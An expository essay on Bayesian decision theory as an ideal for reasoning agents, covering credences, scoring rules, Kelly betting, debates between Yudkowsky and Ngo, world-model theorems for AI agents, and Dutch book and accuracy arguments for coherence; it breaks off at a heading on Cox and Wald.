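# Probability theory as a standard for agents, and how closely they must approximate it

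## The ideal agent and the claim made about real ones

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to reason and act under uncertainty. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a minister and mathematician whose essay on chances was published in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace later developed the idea into a system, and statisticians, philosophers, physicists and roboticists now use it. It began as a theory of how people *should* reason. As the philosopher Michael Rescorla recounts in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), cognitive scientists have since used it to describe how minds actually work.

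This theory has given rise to the claim that an ideal agent reasons by the laws of probability, and that real agents, whether people, animals or machines, succeed to the extent that they approximate this ideal. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what it means, and making that precise requires some formal tools.

### Credences, and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent's credences need not match anything in the world. In Rescorla's example, a biased coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, but someone who thinks it is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads.

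A set of credences is coherent if it obeys three axioms. No credence is below 0. The credence that some possibility or other holds is 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. For example, if the credence that one horse will win a race is 0.2 and the credence that another will win is 0.3, the credence that one of the two will win must be 0.5. The axioms imply that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that every logical truth has a credence of 1, including those nobody has worked out yet.

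The conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the credence in H on the supposition that E is true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not 0.

Conditionalization is the rule for learning. When an agent learns that E is true, and nothing more, its new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E. Its credence in H before learning E is called the prior, and its credence afterward is called the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022) breaks the rule into two steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up its remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

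Suppose a factory machine has a 1% prior probability of a hidden fault. A test catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound machines. The alarm goes off.

| Possibility | Credence before the test | Credence after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, alarm | 0.0090 | 0.154 |
| Fault, no alarm | 0.0010 | 0 |
| No fault, alarm | 0.0495 | 0.846 |
| No fault, no alarm | 0.9405 | 0 |

The two "no alarm" rows go to zero. The other two keep their ratio, 5.5 to 1 in favour of a sound machine, and grow until they fill the whole. Bayes' theorem gets to the same place in one line:

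P(fault | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

The posterior is only 15% because sound machines outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones. Many people expect something nearer 90%. After a second alarm, the 15% becomes the prior, and the same calculation gives about 77% if the test's errors on the two runs are independent.

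### The ideal agent

Credences alone do not tell anyone what to do. For that the theory adds utility, a number for how much the agent wants each outcome, and a rule: choose the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is a weighted average over its possible outcomes *o*,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

though decision theorists still argue about exactly which probabilities belong in the formula. Suppose that stopping the machine for repair costs $200, and that running it with a fault costs $1,000. After one alarm, running on has an expected cost of about $154, so the operator should leave it running. After two alarms the figure is about $766, and the operator should stop it.

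The ideal agent has a coherent prior over everything it considers possible, conditionalizes on whatever it learns, and picks the action that maximizes expected utility. Defenders of this ideal argue, among other things, that an incoherent agent will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. They also argue that some coherent set of credences would be more accurate than the agent's in every possible case.

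This description leaves a lot open, most of all the choice of prior. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the axioms and conditionalization do not settle whether seeing a hundred black ravens and no exceptions should make an agent more confident that the next raven will be black. Some coherent priors raise that credence, while others leave it unchanged or even lower it. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, but objective Bayesians require more, typically that credence be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

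The ideal agent has credences that are precise to infinitely many digits and fit together perfectly, and it is certain of every logical truth. No real agent comes close to this, so the interesting claim concerns how closely real agents approximate the ideal, which requires some measure of distance from it.

### Three ways of being right, and the scores

People who praise an agent's probabilities may mean that they are coherent, calibrated or accurate. Coherent probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory. Calibrated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the things the agent calls 70% likely happen. Accurate probabilities are close to what turns out to be true. An agent's probabilities can easily have one of these properties without having all three.

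The person with the biased coin is perfectly coherent, with 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, and wrong about the coin. Her forecasts of heads come true 30% of the time. (Count her forecasts of tails as well and the errors cancel, so that exactly half of everything she called 50% comes true. Calibration can be a forgiving test.)

In a town where it rains on 120 days out of 400, one forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Another announces 90% on 100 of the days, of which 90 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 300, of which 30 do. Both are coherent and calibrated, but the second is far more accurate and far more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being coherent. If a newspaper prints the first forecaster's chance of rain beside the second's chance of a dry day, every figure is still calibrated, but on most days the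 two add up to 120%. Similarly, a person with a credence of 0.95 in a truth and 0.10 in its negation breaks the probability axioms, but is still much more accurate than someone who coherently gives 0.5 to each.

The 2025 forum post *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out that every coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated, even one who is badly wrong, so an agent's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated.

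Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules, which assign a penalty to each prediction. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the rainy town, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.09. The log score is −log p, where p here is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier penalty (0.98 and just under 1), but the log penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and it is infinite for a forecast of zero.

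Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with credence q who reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The plain distance between p and x lacks this property. Somebody with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so that rule rewards exaggeration.

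KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two whole distributions. For a reference distribution P and an approximation Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the extra log penalty one should expect for forecasting with Q when P is right. For the biased coin, treating it as fair costs about 0.08 per toss. The order of the two matters. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured how far language models' stated posteriors lay from the exact ones, and deliberately put the exact posterior in the place of P, because this version comes down hardest on a model that rules out a hypothesis too early.

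Regret moves from beliefs to actions. It is the value an agent loses by acting as it did instead of taking the best available action or policy:

Regret = V(best available) − V(chosen).

An operator who ignores how rare faults are might take the first alarm to mean a 90% chance of a fault and stop the machine. Stopping costs her $200, while leaving it running would cost $154 on average under the correct posterior, so her expected regret is about $46. An operator who puts the chance at 10% is also wrong about the probability, but she leaves the machine running, so her expected regret is zero.

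### What the claim could mean

Probability theory can serve, first of all, as a yardstick. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has done much to popularize the Bayesian ideal, defends this use in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). He compares Bayesian updating to the Carnot cycle, a theoretical heat engine that no real engine can outperform, and to the shortest path through a maze. The shortest path exists whether or not anyone has a method for finding it, and walkers can compare their routes with it. Likewise, he argues, no other way of updating has a higher expected score than the Bayesian one. (The expectation here is by the agent's own prior, which may be a poor one.)

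The maze also shows why a standard for measuring performance is a bad set of instructions. A walker with a weak memory does well to keep her left hand on the wall. Even if the owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path, she may be wiser to ignore him, because breaking her rule once can leave her circling a detached group of walls. Philosophers make a similar distinction between norms for how things ought to be and norms for what someone ought to do given her limits.

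A bolder claim is that probability theory explains why real agents reach true beliefs. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that they can do so only if something in their workings approximates Bayesian inference, even if it doesn't look Bayesian on the surface. On this view, finding the Bayesian structure in a method shows why it works. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* disputes this on historical grounds, arguing that statisticians mostly look for methods that work and find a Bayesian rationale later, if there is one.

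Probability theory can also serve as a procedure for making decisions. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a version for people. A person states what they expect to observe, assigns probabilities and values to the outcomes, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. For example, a traveller with a 1% chance of using insurance that refunds $500 would not buy it for $10, because the expected refund is only $5. Karnofsky does not recommend the full procedure for most decisions, because listing every outcome and value is too much work. He finds it most useful for important choices where rules of thumb give little help. Bayesian statisticians follow the procedure more literally, by writing programs that carry out the ideal agent's inference on a particular dataset.

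One can accept any of these without the others. The maze-walker has a standard for judging a route but no method for finding one. A statistician may use Bayesian software every day without having an opinion about why Einstein's reasoning succeeded.

That statistician is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a weak Bayesian in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). Weak Bayesianism is the view that the mathematics is a useful set of tools, very often the right one. Strong Bayesianism is the view that it defines an ideal of rationality which should shape how we think about all less capable agents, so it includes the yardstick and usually the explanation too. Ngo accepts the tools but objects that nobody has given a principled account of what being *more like* an ideal Bayesian involves. In a dialogue, he has a literal-minded character try to become more like one. She works out her credences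 to as many digits as she can and invents far-fetched hypotheses to avoid leaving any out. She also stops testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from doing so. Each step brings her closer to the ideal in some respect but is a bad idea for a human being.

This seriously weakens the case for probability theory as a procedure to follow, at least as a general rule for people. It does less to weaken the case for probability theory as a standard for judging forecasts, because a proper scoring rule measures results, whether or not the forecaster's habits resemble an ideal agent's. Ngo himself wants credences judged that way.

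### Explicit and implicit probabilities

An agent can also approximate the ideal without producing a number. Karnofsky notes that the theorems behind expected utility only require an agent to act *as if* it had probabilities and values. Similarly, most people do not count calories, yet they eat roughly the same amount each day, as if they did.

Explicit probabilities are easier to check than implicit ones. Filbry and colleagues asked language models to state their probabilities and found that the models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. Failing such a test reveals little about implicit probabilities. Many people give incoherent answers to probability puzzles, but Rescorla regards this as weak evidence about what their perceptual systems do, much as a poor mark in a logic course is weak evidence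 that a student never makes deductions. A physical system can encode credences without listing them. For example, it might store only the mean and variance of a bell curve, which determine the probability of every interval, or it might produce random samples in which each outcome appears in proportion to its credence.

Implicit probabilities are too easy to find. One can "explain" why a lectern stays put by saying that it strongly desires to be exactly where it is and firmly believes that it is there. The philosopher Ned Block cites an experiment on pea plants. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. Expected utility theory recommends this pattern, given a suitable utility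 function, yet a pea plant has no nervous system. Block suggests that our perceptual systems may also only behave as if they were Bayesian.

Rescorla replies that nobody has proposed a prior for the pea plant or predicted anything new from one. In models of human vision, by contrast, a single prior that favours slow speeds accounts for a range of motion illusions, including the way low-contrast objects seem to move more slowly than they do. Such priors also shift when experimenters change the surroundings, in some studies with almost no feedback that could have trained the new responses directly. Block answers that whatever mimics a prior might also mimic a change of prior. That is possible, but Rescorla has the stronger argument for these cases until someone builds a rival model that predicts as much. His standard is sensible for the explanatory reading in general: a Bayesian description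 of a successful agent explains its success only if it predicts something that a bare record of the agent's behaviour would not.

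## The argument that forming true beliefs requires something Bayesian

The main argument that probability theory explains why agents reach true beliefs comes from *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. If a machine keeps a wheel spinning although nobody has plugged it in, anyone who trusts the laws of physics will look for a hidden battery. Yudkowsky thinks that when a mind keeps arriving at true beliefs, we should look for an explanation in the same way, and that we will always find something Bayesian.

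He starts by treating knowledge as mutual information between a mind and its surroundings. Mutual information is the amount one learns, on average, about one thing by looking at another. For a part of the world S and a state of mind M it is

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) × log₂( P(s, m) / (P(s) × P(m)) ),

measured in bits. If S and M are independent, it is zero. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 boxes, a mind that knows which box it is has 10 bits.

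Yudkowsky appeals to the second law of thermodynamics to argue that mutual information cannot appear from nowhere. Somebody who knew the positions and velocities of a gas's molecules could turn its heat into useful work, so gaining that knowledge without evidence would violate the second law, just as it would if a glass of hot water turned itself into ice cubes and electricity. If a mind has no information about S on Monday and 10 bits on Tuesday, it must have met evidence in between and processed some of that evidence, on at least some occasions, in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes. Yudkowsky extends this to the parts of a mind, arguing that any part that helps to find the truth must have a little Bayesian structure, even if that structure is visible only when the part is considered together with its surroundings.

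### What evidence can carry

The formal core of the argument is sound and does not need the physics. Information theorists call it the data-processing inequality. Let E be the evidence a mind receives. If S affects M only through E, then

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; E).

The proof is short. There are two ways to break up the information that E and M together carry about S:

I(S; E) + I(S; M | E) = I(S; M) + I(S; E | M).

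M adds no information about S for someone who already has E, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

In the earlier factory example, where a machine has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, an operator who knows only that figure lacks about 0.081 bits of information about whether a particular machine is faulty. One run of the test provides about 0.033 bits on average, and no method of interpreting the result can extract more.

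An operator who applies Bayes' rule keeps all 0.033 bits of information about the machine's state, since her posterior depends on whether the alarm went off. But a photograph of the alarm panel keeps them too, and so does an operator who concludes that a machine is faulty when the alarm stays silent and working when it goes off, even though about 95% of her conclusions are false.

So the inequality limits how much a mind can know about S, but a mind can satisfy it and still have false beliefs about S. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs an extra step, from having information to interpreting it correctly. This step is plausible. If someone's beliefs are true far more often than they would be by chance, something must have paired alarms with faults and silence with their absence, such as an engineer's training or years of trial and error.

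### A necessary condition, and a loose one

Even with the extra step, the argument shows only that a successful mind has *some* Bayesian structure, not that more structure brings more success. Suppose one operator has a single test and applies Bayes' theorem perfectly. A machine is still probably sound after an alarm, so she never declares a fault, and she is wrong about 1% of machines. A second operator has never heard of Bayes' theorem, but he runs the test twice and declares a fault when both runs raise an alarm. If the test's errors are independent, he is wrong about only 0.4% of machines, because his extra evidence matters more than her better use of a single result.

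The Bayesian structure may also be outside the mind. *Against strong bayesianism* considers a version of Blockhead, Ned Block's hypothetical AI that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. Ngo's version lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, so for a million years it would behave like an ideal agent without doing anything that resembles reasoning. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because whatever filled in the table needed either evidence or extraordinary luck. But the Bayesian structure is then in the process that produced the table, and someone couldn't find it by examining how Blockhead itself works.

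Evolution raises the same difficulty with real animals. A brain could grow up with accurate expectations about the world because its ancestors with worse ones died out, without having observed anything itself. The usual reply is that natural selection is itself a kind of Bayesian inference. If a share pᵢ of a population carries variant i, and that variant has fitness wᵢ, its share in the next generation is

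pᵢ × wᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ.

This is Bayes' theorem, with shares in place of credences and fitness in place of the probability of the evidence. The reply works, but the evidence acted on a lineage over millions of years, so nothing follows about how any one animal's brain works. Selection also favors leaving more offspring, so inherited expectations will be accurate only where mistakes reduce the number of offspring.

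Nor does the argument run in reverse. A mind with flawless Bayesian structure can fail to find the truth if its prior is bad enough. An agent whose prior says that long runs are about to end will treat each sunrise as a reason to expect darkness tomorrow, and it can go on conditionalizing correctly while its predictions get worse. (A prior that leaves the truth out altogether causes further trouble.)

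Yudkowsky concedes that merely knowing a form of thinking is Bayesian does not help much with design. Someone who cannot trace how the probabilities flow has, in his word, only a "password". Similarly, the conservation of energy guarantees that a spinning wheel has a power source, but knowing this is not enough to build a motor.

### Where closeness pays in exact proportion

Ngo's essay originally quoted a stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that any approximation "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". Ngo replaced the line after a commenter pointed out that he had not properly rebutted it. Yudkowsky's claim is exactly right for forecasts judged by the log score. The expected extra penalty for forecasting with Q when P is correct is KL(P ‖ Q), so reducing this divergence reduces the forecaster's expected penalty by the same amount.

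This may look like a trick, since KL divergence is more or less that penalty by definition. But the same quantity turns up in money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of ball games over a noisy private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. Betting everything each time maximizes his expected wealth, but he is practically certain to go broke if he keeps it up. So he stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital. If his bets win with probability q, his capital grows in the long run by

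G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

bits per bet, where one bit is a doubling. Growth is fastest when f = 2q − 1.

Suppose three gamblers use this rule to bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each starts with $100 and trusts her own credence, and the coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses.

| Credence in heads | Stake | Growth per bet (bits) | KL divergence from the truth (bits) | Capital after 100 bets |
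|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0.0290 | $100 |
| 0.6 | 20% | +0.0290 | 0 | $749 |
| 0.7 | 40% | −0.0035 | 0.0326 | $78 |

The gambler with a credence of 0.7 falls short of the best possible growth rate by 0.0326 bits per bet, which is the KL divergence of her credence from the true probability. Although she is right that the coin favours heads, she ends up poorer than the gambler who has no idea which side it favours and doesn't bet.

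More generally, *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains that the rate at which a gambler's wealth grows is the bookmaker's divergence from the truth minus her own. She makes money only if her forecast is closer to the truth than his. Even odds amount to a forecast of 0.5, which by this measure is slightly closer to 0.6 than 0.7 is.

*The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) divides up growth differently, for gamblers who receive tips and bet at fair odds. Their growth rate is the mutual information between tips and outcomes, minus the average KL divergence between the probabilities they should hold after each tip and the ones they do hold. The divergence is the growth they lose by misreading the tips. This is the nearest thing to a precise version of Yudkowsky's argument. An operator who takes her alarms to mean the opposite of what they do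 would have the full mutual information but lose far more than that to the divergence.

The result depends on conditions that often fail. Kelly himself describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return. On the 60% coin, credences of 0.6 and 0.7 lead him to the same bet, so the error costs him nothing. Many single decisions are like this. Even where winnings compound, the formula describes the long run. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), a gambler betting on a limited number of races has to trade faster growth against a higher chance of success.

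The betting case has a more basic limitation. All three gamblers have coherent credences and follow the same betting rule, so they differ in accuracy but not in how Bayesian their reasoning is. The one at 0.7 may have conditionalized perfectly on a misleading run of heads. If P is instead the exact posterior and Q an approximation to it, the proportion does concern closeness to the Bayesian answer. But the extra penalty is then what the ideal agent expects, and its expectations are only as good as its prior.

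### The models inside capable agents

Kelly's rule requires the gambler to act on a credence, but many successful agents, including many AI systems, learn by trial and error without explicitly predicting anything. AI researchers call these agents model-free, as opposed to model-based agents, which learn to predict the effects of their actions and use the predictions to plan. If the explanatory claim is right, a good model-free agent should still contain something like probabilities. Two theorems from Google DeepMind give conditions under which it must contain them.

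Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that can change. They model the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. A change, or shift, is an intervention on one or more variables. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must then choose well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment.

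The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. In the factory, stopping the machine costs $200 and running it with a fault costs $1,000, so stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. Suppose that after the alarm goes off, a tester secretly swaps in a faulty machine with some probability, and the operator knows that probability. If she always chooses well, she will switch to stopping the machine when the chance of a swap passes about 5.5%. Anyone can work back from that threshold to the 15% chance of a fault without a swap, even if she has never stated it.

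Richens and Everitt do this for whole causal networks. For almost all decision tasks of their kind, if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local shifts, its choices determine the entire causal network behind its utility, including variables it never observes. If the agent has a small regret, one can still recover an approximate network from its choices. The errors in that network grow in proportion to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the model's errors. This is a second setting where a closer approximation brings a proportional reduction in regret, at least when the errors are small.

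The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with shifts to *every* variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. The second assumption holds for classifying an image or making a diagnosis, but not for most of what people ordinarily call acting in the world.

The second theorem deals with action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, placed an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state in full, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", and the depth n of a goal is the number of steps in the sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.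 One can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the agent must try a certain action 100 times in a certain state, and can choose between two goals. One is for the action to lead to a particular next state at most k times, and the other is for it to do so more than k times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when k is around 30, the probability of that transition is around 0.3.

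With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001. So agents that can carry out longer plans must contain more accurate models. But for a rare event with P = 0.001 and the same δ, the bound at depth 101 is almost five times P, so an agent can be very capable and have little idea how likely the event is.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives. This result is encouraging, although the environment was very small.

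Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since removed two of the restrictions, so that the result also covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that randomize their actions, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that acts partly at random must therefore still contain a model, though for a given depth the probabilities can be inferred less precisely from its choices.

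These results depend heavily on the agent being general. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent that specializes in one reward function reveals an intermediate amount. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), if we start from complete ignorance of the environment, an optimal policy for a single reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of the environment consists of 1,900 separate probabilities.

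These theorems improve on a 1970 result often summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues point out that the 1970 proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would meet this condition. The new theorems also avoid the problem of the lectern that "believes" it is where it should be, because the extracted probabilities must match the real environment.

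Still, the theorems show only that the information is in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the agent need not use it to plan, and a lookup table with an entry for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem. The agent in the theorem has also finished learning about a world whose probabilities never change, so the result doesn't show whether it learned by anything like conditionalization. The theorems therefore support the claim that capable agents contain approximately correct probabilities, but not the claim that they reason as Bayes' rule prescribes.

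### Could the claim be false?

Ngo's objection in *Against strong bayesianism* applies to that gap. He thinks an ideal Bayesian is a different kind of thing from a mind. To be sure that the truth is among its hypotheses, it has to consider every way the universe could be, which in practice means every possible computer program. To update on evidence, it has to run all of these programs up to the moment the evidence arrives. Ngo calls this simulating every possible universe, and he expects it to reveal about as much about thinking as Blockhead does.

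One commenter replied sarcastically that we should then also give up thermodynamics, which describes the limit of infinitely many particles, and the analysis of algorithms, which describes the limit of large inputs. This is a good reply, because idealizations at infinity are often extremely useful. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that we should be surprised when they are useful and check each time, noting that the fastest known methods for multiplying very large matrices are useless in practice. Ngo warned that when nobody has a well-tested theory of something, it is easy to overrate the best available mathematics, because proofs are the only thing that looks like progress. Both sides seem right here, so we still need to check whether the Bayesian idealization is useful.

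Ngo's other complaint, which he makes in the comments, is that nobody could falsify the Bayesian ideal as its defenders present it. Somebody suggested testing it by finding a problem where one can calculate what the ideal agent would do, and then beating that agent. But if a method did beat it, defenders could blame the agent's prior, since no method has a higher expected score according to that prior.

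A better answer came from a commenter who had worked on the spelling and grammar checker of a large company. After years of tweaks, nobody there remembered that the program was basically combining a prior with evidence. The commenter reconstructed the mathematics and noticed that two exponents, which weighted the evidence for and against a correction, had different values. There was no good Bayesian reason for this. The cause turned out to be that some of the test data had leaked into the training data. Fixing the tests and making the exponents equal improved the program. It is only an anecdote, but in this case the Bayesian reading of a program led someone to a bug that others had missed. (The repaired program was still not strictly Bayesian, because the shared exponent was not 1.)

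A Bayesian can also make a bolder prediction, that AI techniques which approximate probability theory and utility maximization will tend to work best. The natural alternative is model-free learning. Two arguments support the prediction: every learner has assumptions, whether stated or not, and a learner that first models the world can make better use of limited data. The record so far is mixed, and Richens and colleagues cite impressive agents of both kinds. Their theorem also makes the prediction harder to test. If a sufficiently general model-free agent must contain a model of its world, its success counts only against building the model in by hand, not against the idea that success requires a model.

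That leaves efficiency as the better test, and Ngo and his commenters argued about it in 2020. Ngo said that other methods work much better for most of the applications Bayesians boast of, and placed himself in the "throw a massive neural network at it" camp. His opponent replied that neural networks need astronomical amounts of data and would fail at a small company with a few thousand data points, and that with enough data any stupid algorithm will work. This reply is now partly out of date, because networks pretrained on huge amounts of other data can learn a new task from a handful of examples. Whether this counts for or against the Bayesians depends on whether pretraining gives a network something that works like a prior.

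## What incoherence costs, and whether less of it is better

The three gamblers who bet on the biased coin were all coherent, so to see what harm incoherence does, we need an agent who breaks the axioms. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that a certain bill will pass this year (A) and a credence of 0.6 that it won't (not-A). Her credences add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. Philosophers have two main arguments, one about bets and one about accuracy, that this is a mistake whether or not the bill passes.

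### Losing money for certain

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the betting argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose the woman has credence 0.6 in A, that the bill passes, and also 0.6 that it fails. She should then regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes, and for one that pays $1 if it fails. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so she loses $0.20 whether or not the bill passes. If both her credences had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from her for $0.80 and collected $1.

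Other violations are just as easy to exploit. Suppose someone has credence 0.2 that one horse will win, 0.3 that another will, and only 0.4 that one of the two will. She will buy a ticket on each horse for $0.50 in total and sell a ticket on the pair for $0.40. The payouts cancel out whatever the result, so she loses $0.10. A coherent agent is safe from this. Every fair bet has an expected value of zero by her own credences, so any collection of fair bets does too, whereas a collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

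That result is mathematical, and deriving a rule about belief from it takes further premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets these out: an agent's credences make certain bets acceptable to her, incoherent credences make a losing set of bets acceptable, and it is irrational to be open to such a loss. Because the agent can refuse to bet, many defenders treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the woman values them at $1.20 when she considers them one at a time, which is inconsistent whether or not anyone offers her a bet. A critic can still ask why someone who finds two bets fair separately must also find them fair together, since that is close to the additivity axiom that the argument is supposed to establish. This is still an assumption, though a modest one for small sums of money.

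The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give an example. An agent has a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", and 0.2 in "not B". If she learns B, conditionalization requires her to raise "A and B" to 0.5, but she plans to leave it at 0.4. Knowing this, a bookmaker sells her two tickets:

- for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true;
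- for $0.08, a ticket that pays $0.40 if B is false.

If B is false, she gets back $0.40 of her $0.48. If B is true, her credence in A is now 0.4, so she sells the first ticket back to the bookmaker for $0.40. Either way she has lost $0.08.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest share of an agent's wealth that a bookmaker can extract for certain when she cannot lose more than she has. That share is D / (1 + D), where D is the distance between her present predictions and the ones she expects to have after updating. On a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities, so an agent who says 0.6 today and expects to say 0.5 on average tomorrow can lose about 9% of her wealth. She may still be a good forecaster, because the loss comes from her predictions disagreeing with each other, not with the facts.

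### Being less accurate for certain

In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce published an argument based on accuracy instead of money. Suppose we add up the Brier penalties for the woman's two credences. If the bill passes, her total is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6² = 0.52, and if it fails her total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.50 in both cases. So the woman can work out, without learning anything about the bill, that those credences are more accurate than hers.

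Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, for any finite list of statements and any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty in every possible case. No coherent set has a rival whose penalty is lower in some cases and never higher. In their example of incoherence, someone gives an event E a higher credence than F, even though E cannot happen without F. For instance, E might be snow tomorrow, and F might be snow or rain.

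| What happens | Penalty for 0.95 on E and 0.55 on F | Penalty for 0.60 on E and 0.90 on F |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Rain only | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.17 |

The proof is easiest to see for a single statement and its negation. The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The woman's point, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the true corner, so by Pythagoras's theorem her penalty exceeds that of (0.5, 0.5) by the squared length of the path, 0.02, whichever corner is the true one. With more statements the line becomes a many-sided solid, and for other scoring rules Predd and colleagues replace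 squared distance with a generalization of it, but the idea is the same.

The philosophical argument again assumes that accuracy is what makes credences good, that a proper scoring rule measures it, and that it is irrational to keep credences when one can tell that certain others are bound to be better. The argument depends on the choice of score. Under plain distance from the truth, the woman's credences get a penalty of 1, as do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and no others are certain to do better. With three possibilities of which exactly one is true, plain distance favours incoherence. Someone who gives each a third gets a penalty of 4/3, while someone who gives all three zero gets 1. Defenders reply that a coherent agent should not expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, which rules out plain distance. This is reasonable, though a sceptic may object that it already assumes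 there is nothing wrong with coherent credences.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that do not simply add up the penalties for separate statements. Kelley (2022), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, points out that earlier proofs covered only finite sets of statements, and begins to extend them to infinite sets. De Finetti had already shown that credences are open to a Dutch book if and only if some other credences have a lower Brier penalty in every case, so the betting and accuracy arguments count against exactly the same agents. The arguments show that an incoherent agent's credences have a flaw she could detect by reasoning alone, but not that a coherent agent's credences are good.

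### Cox and Wald

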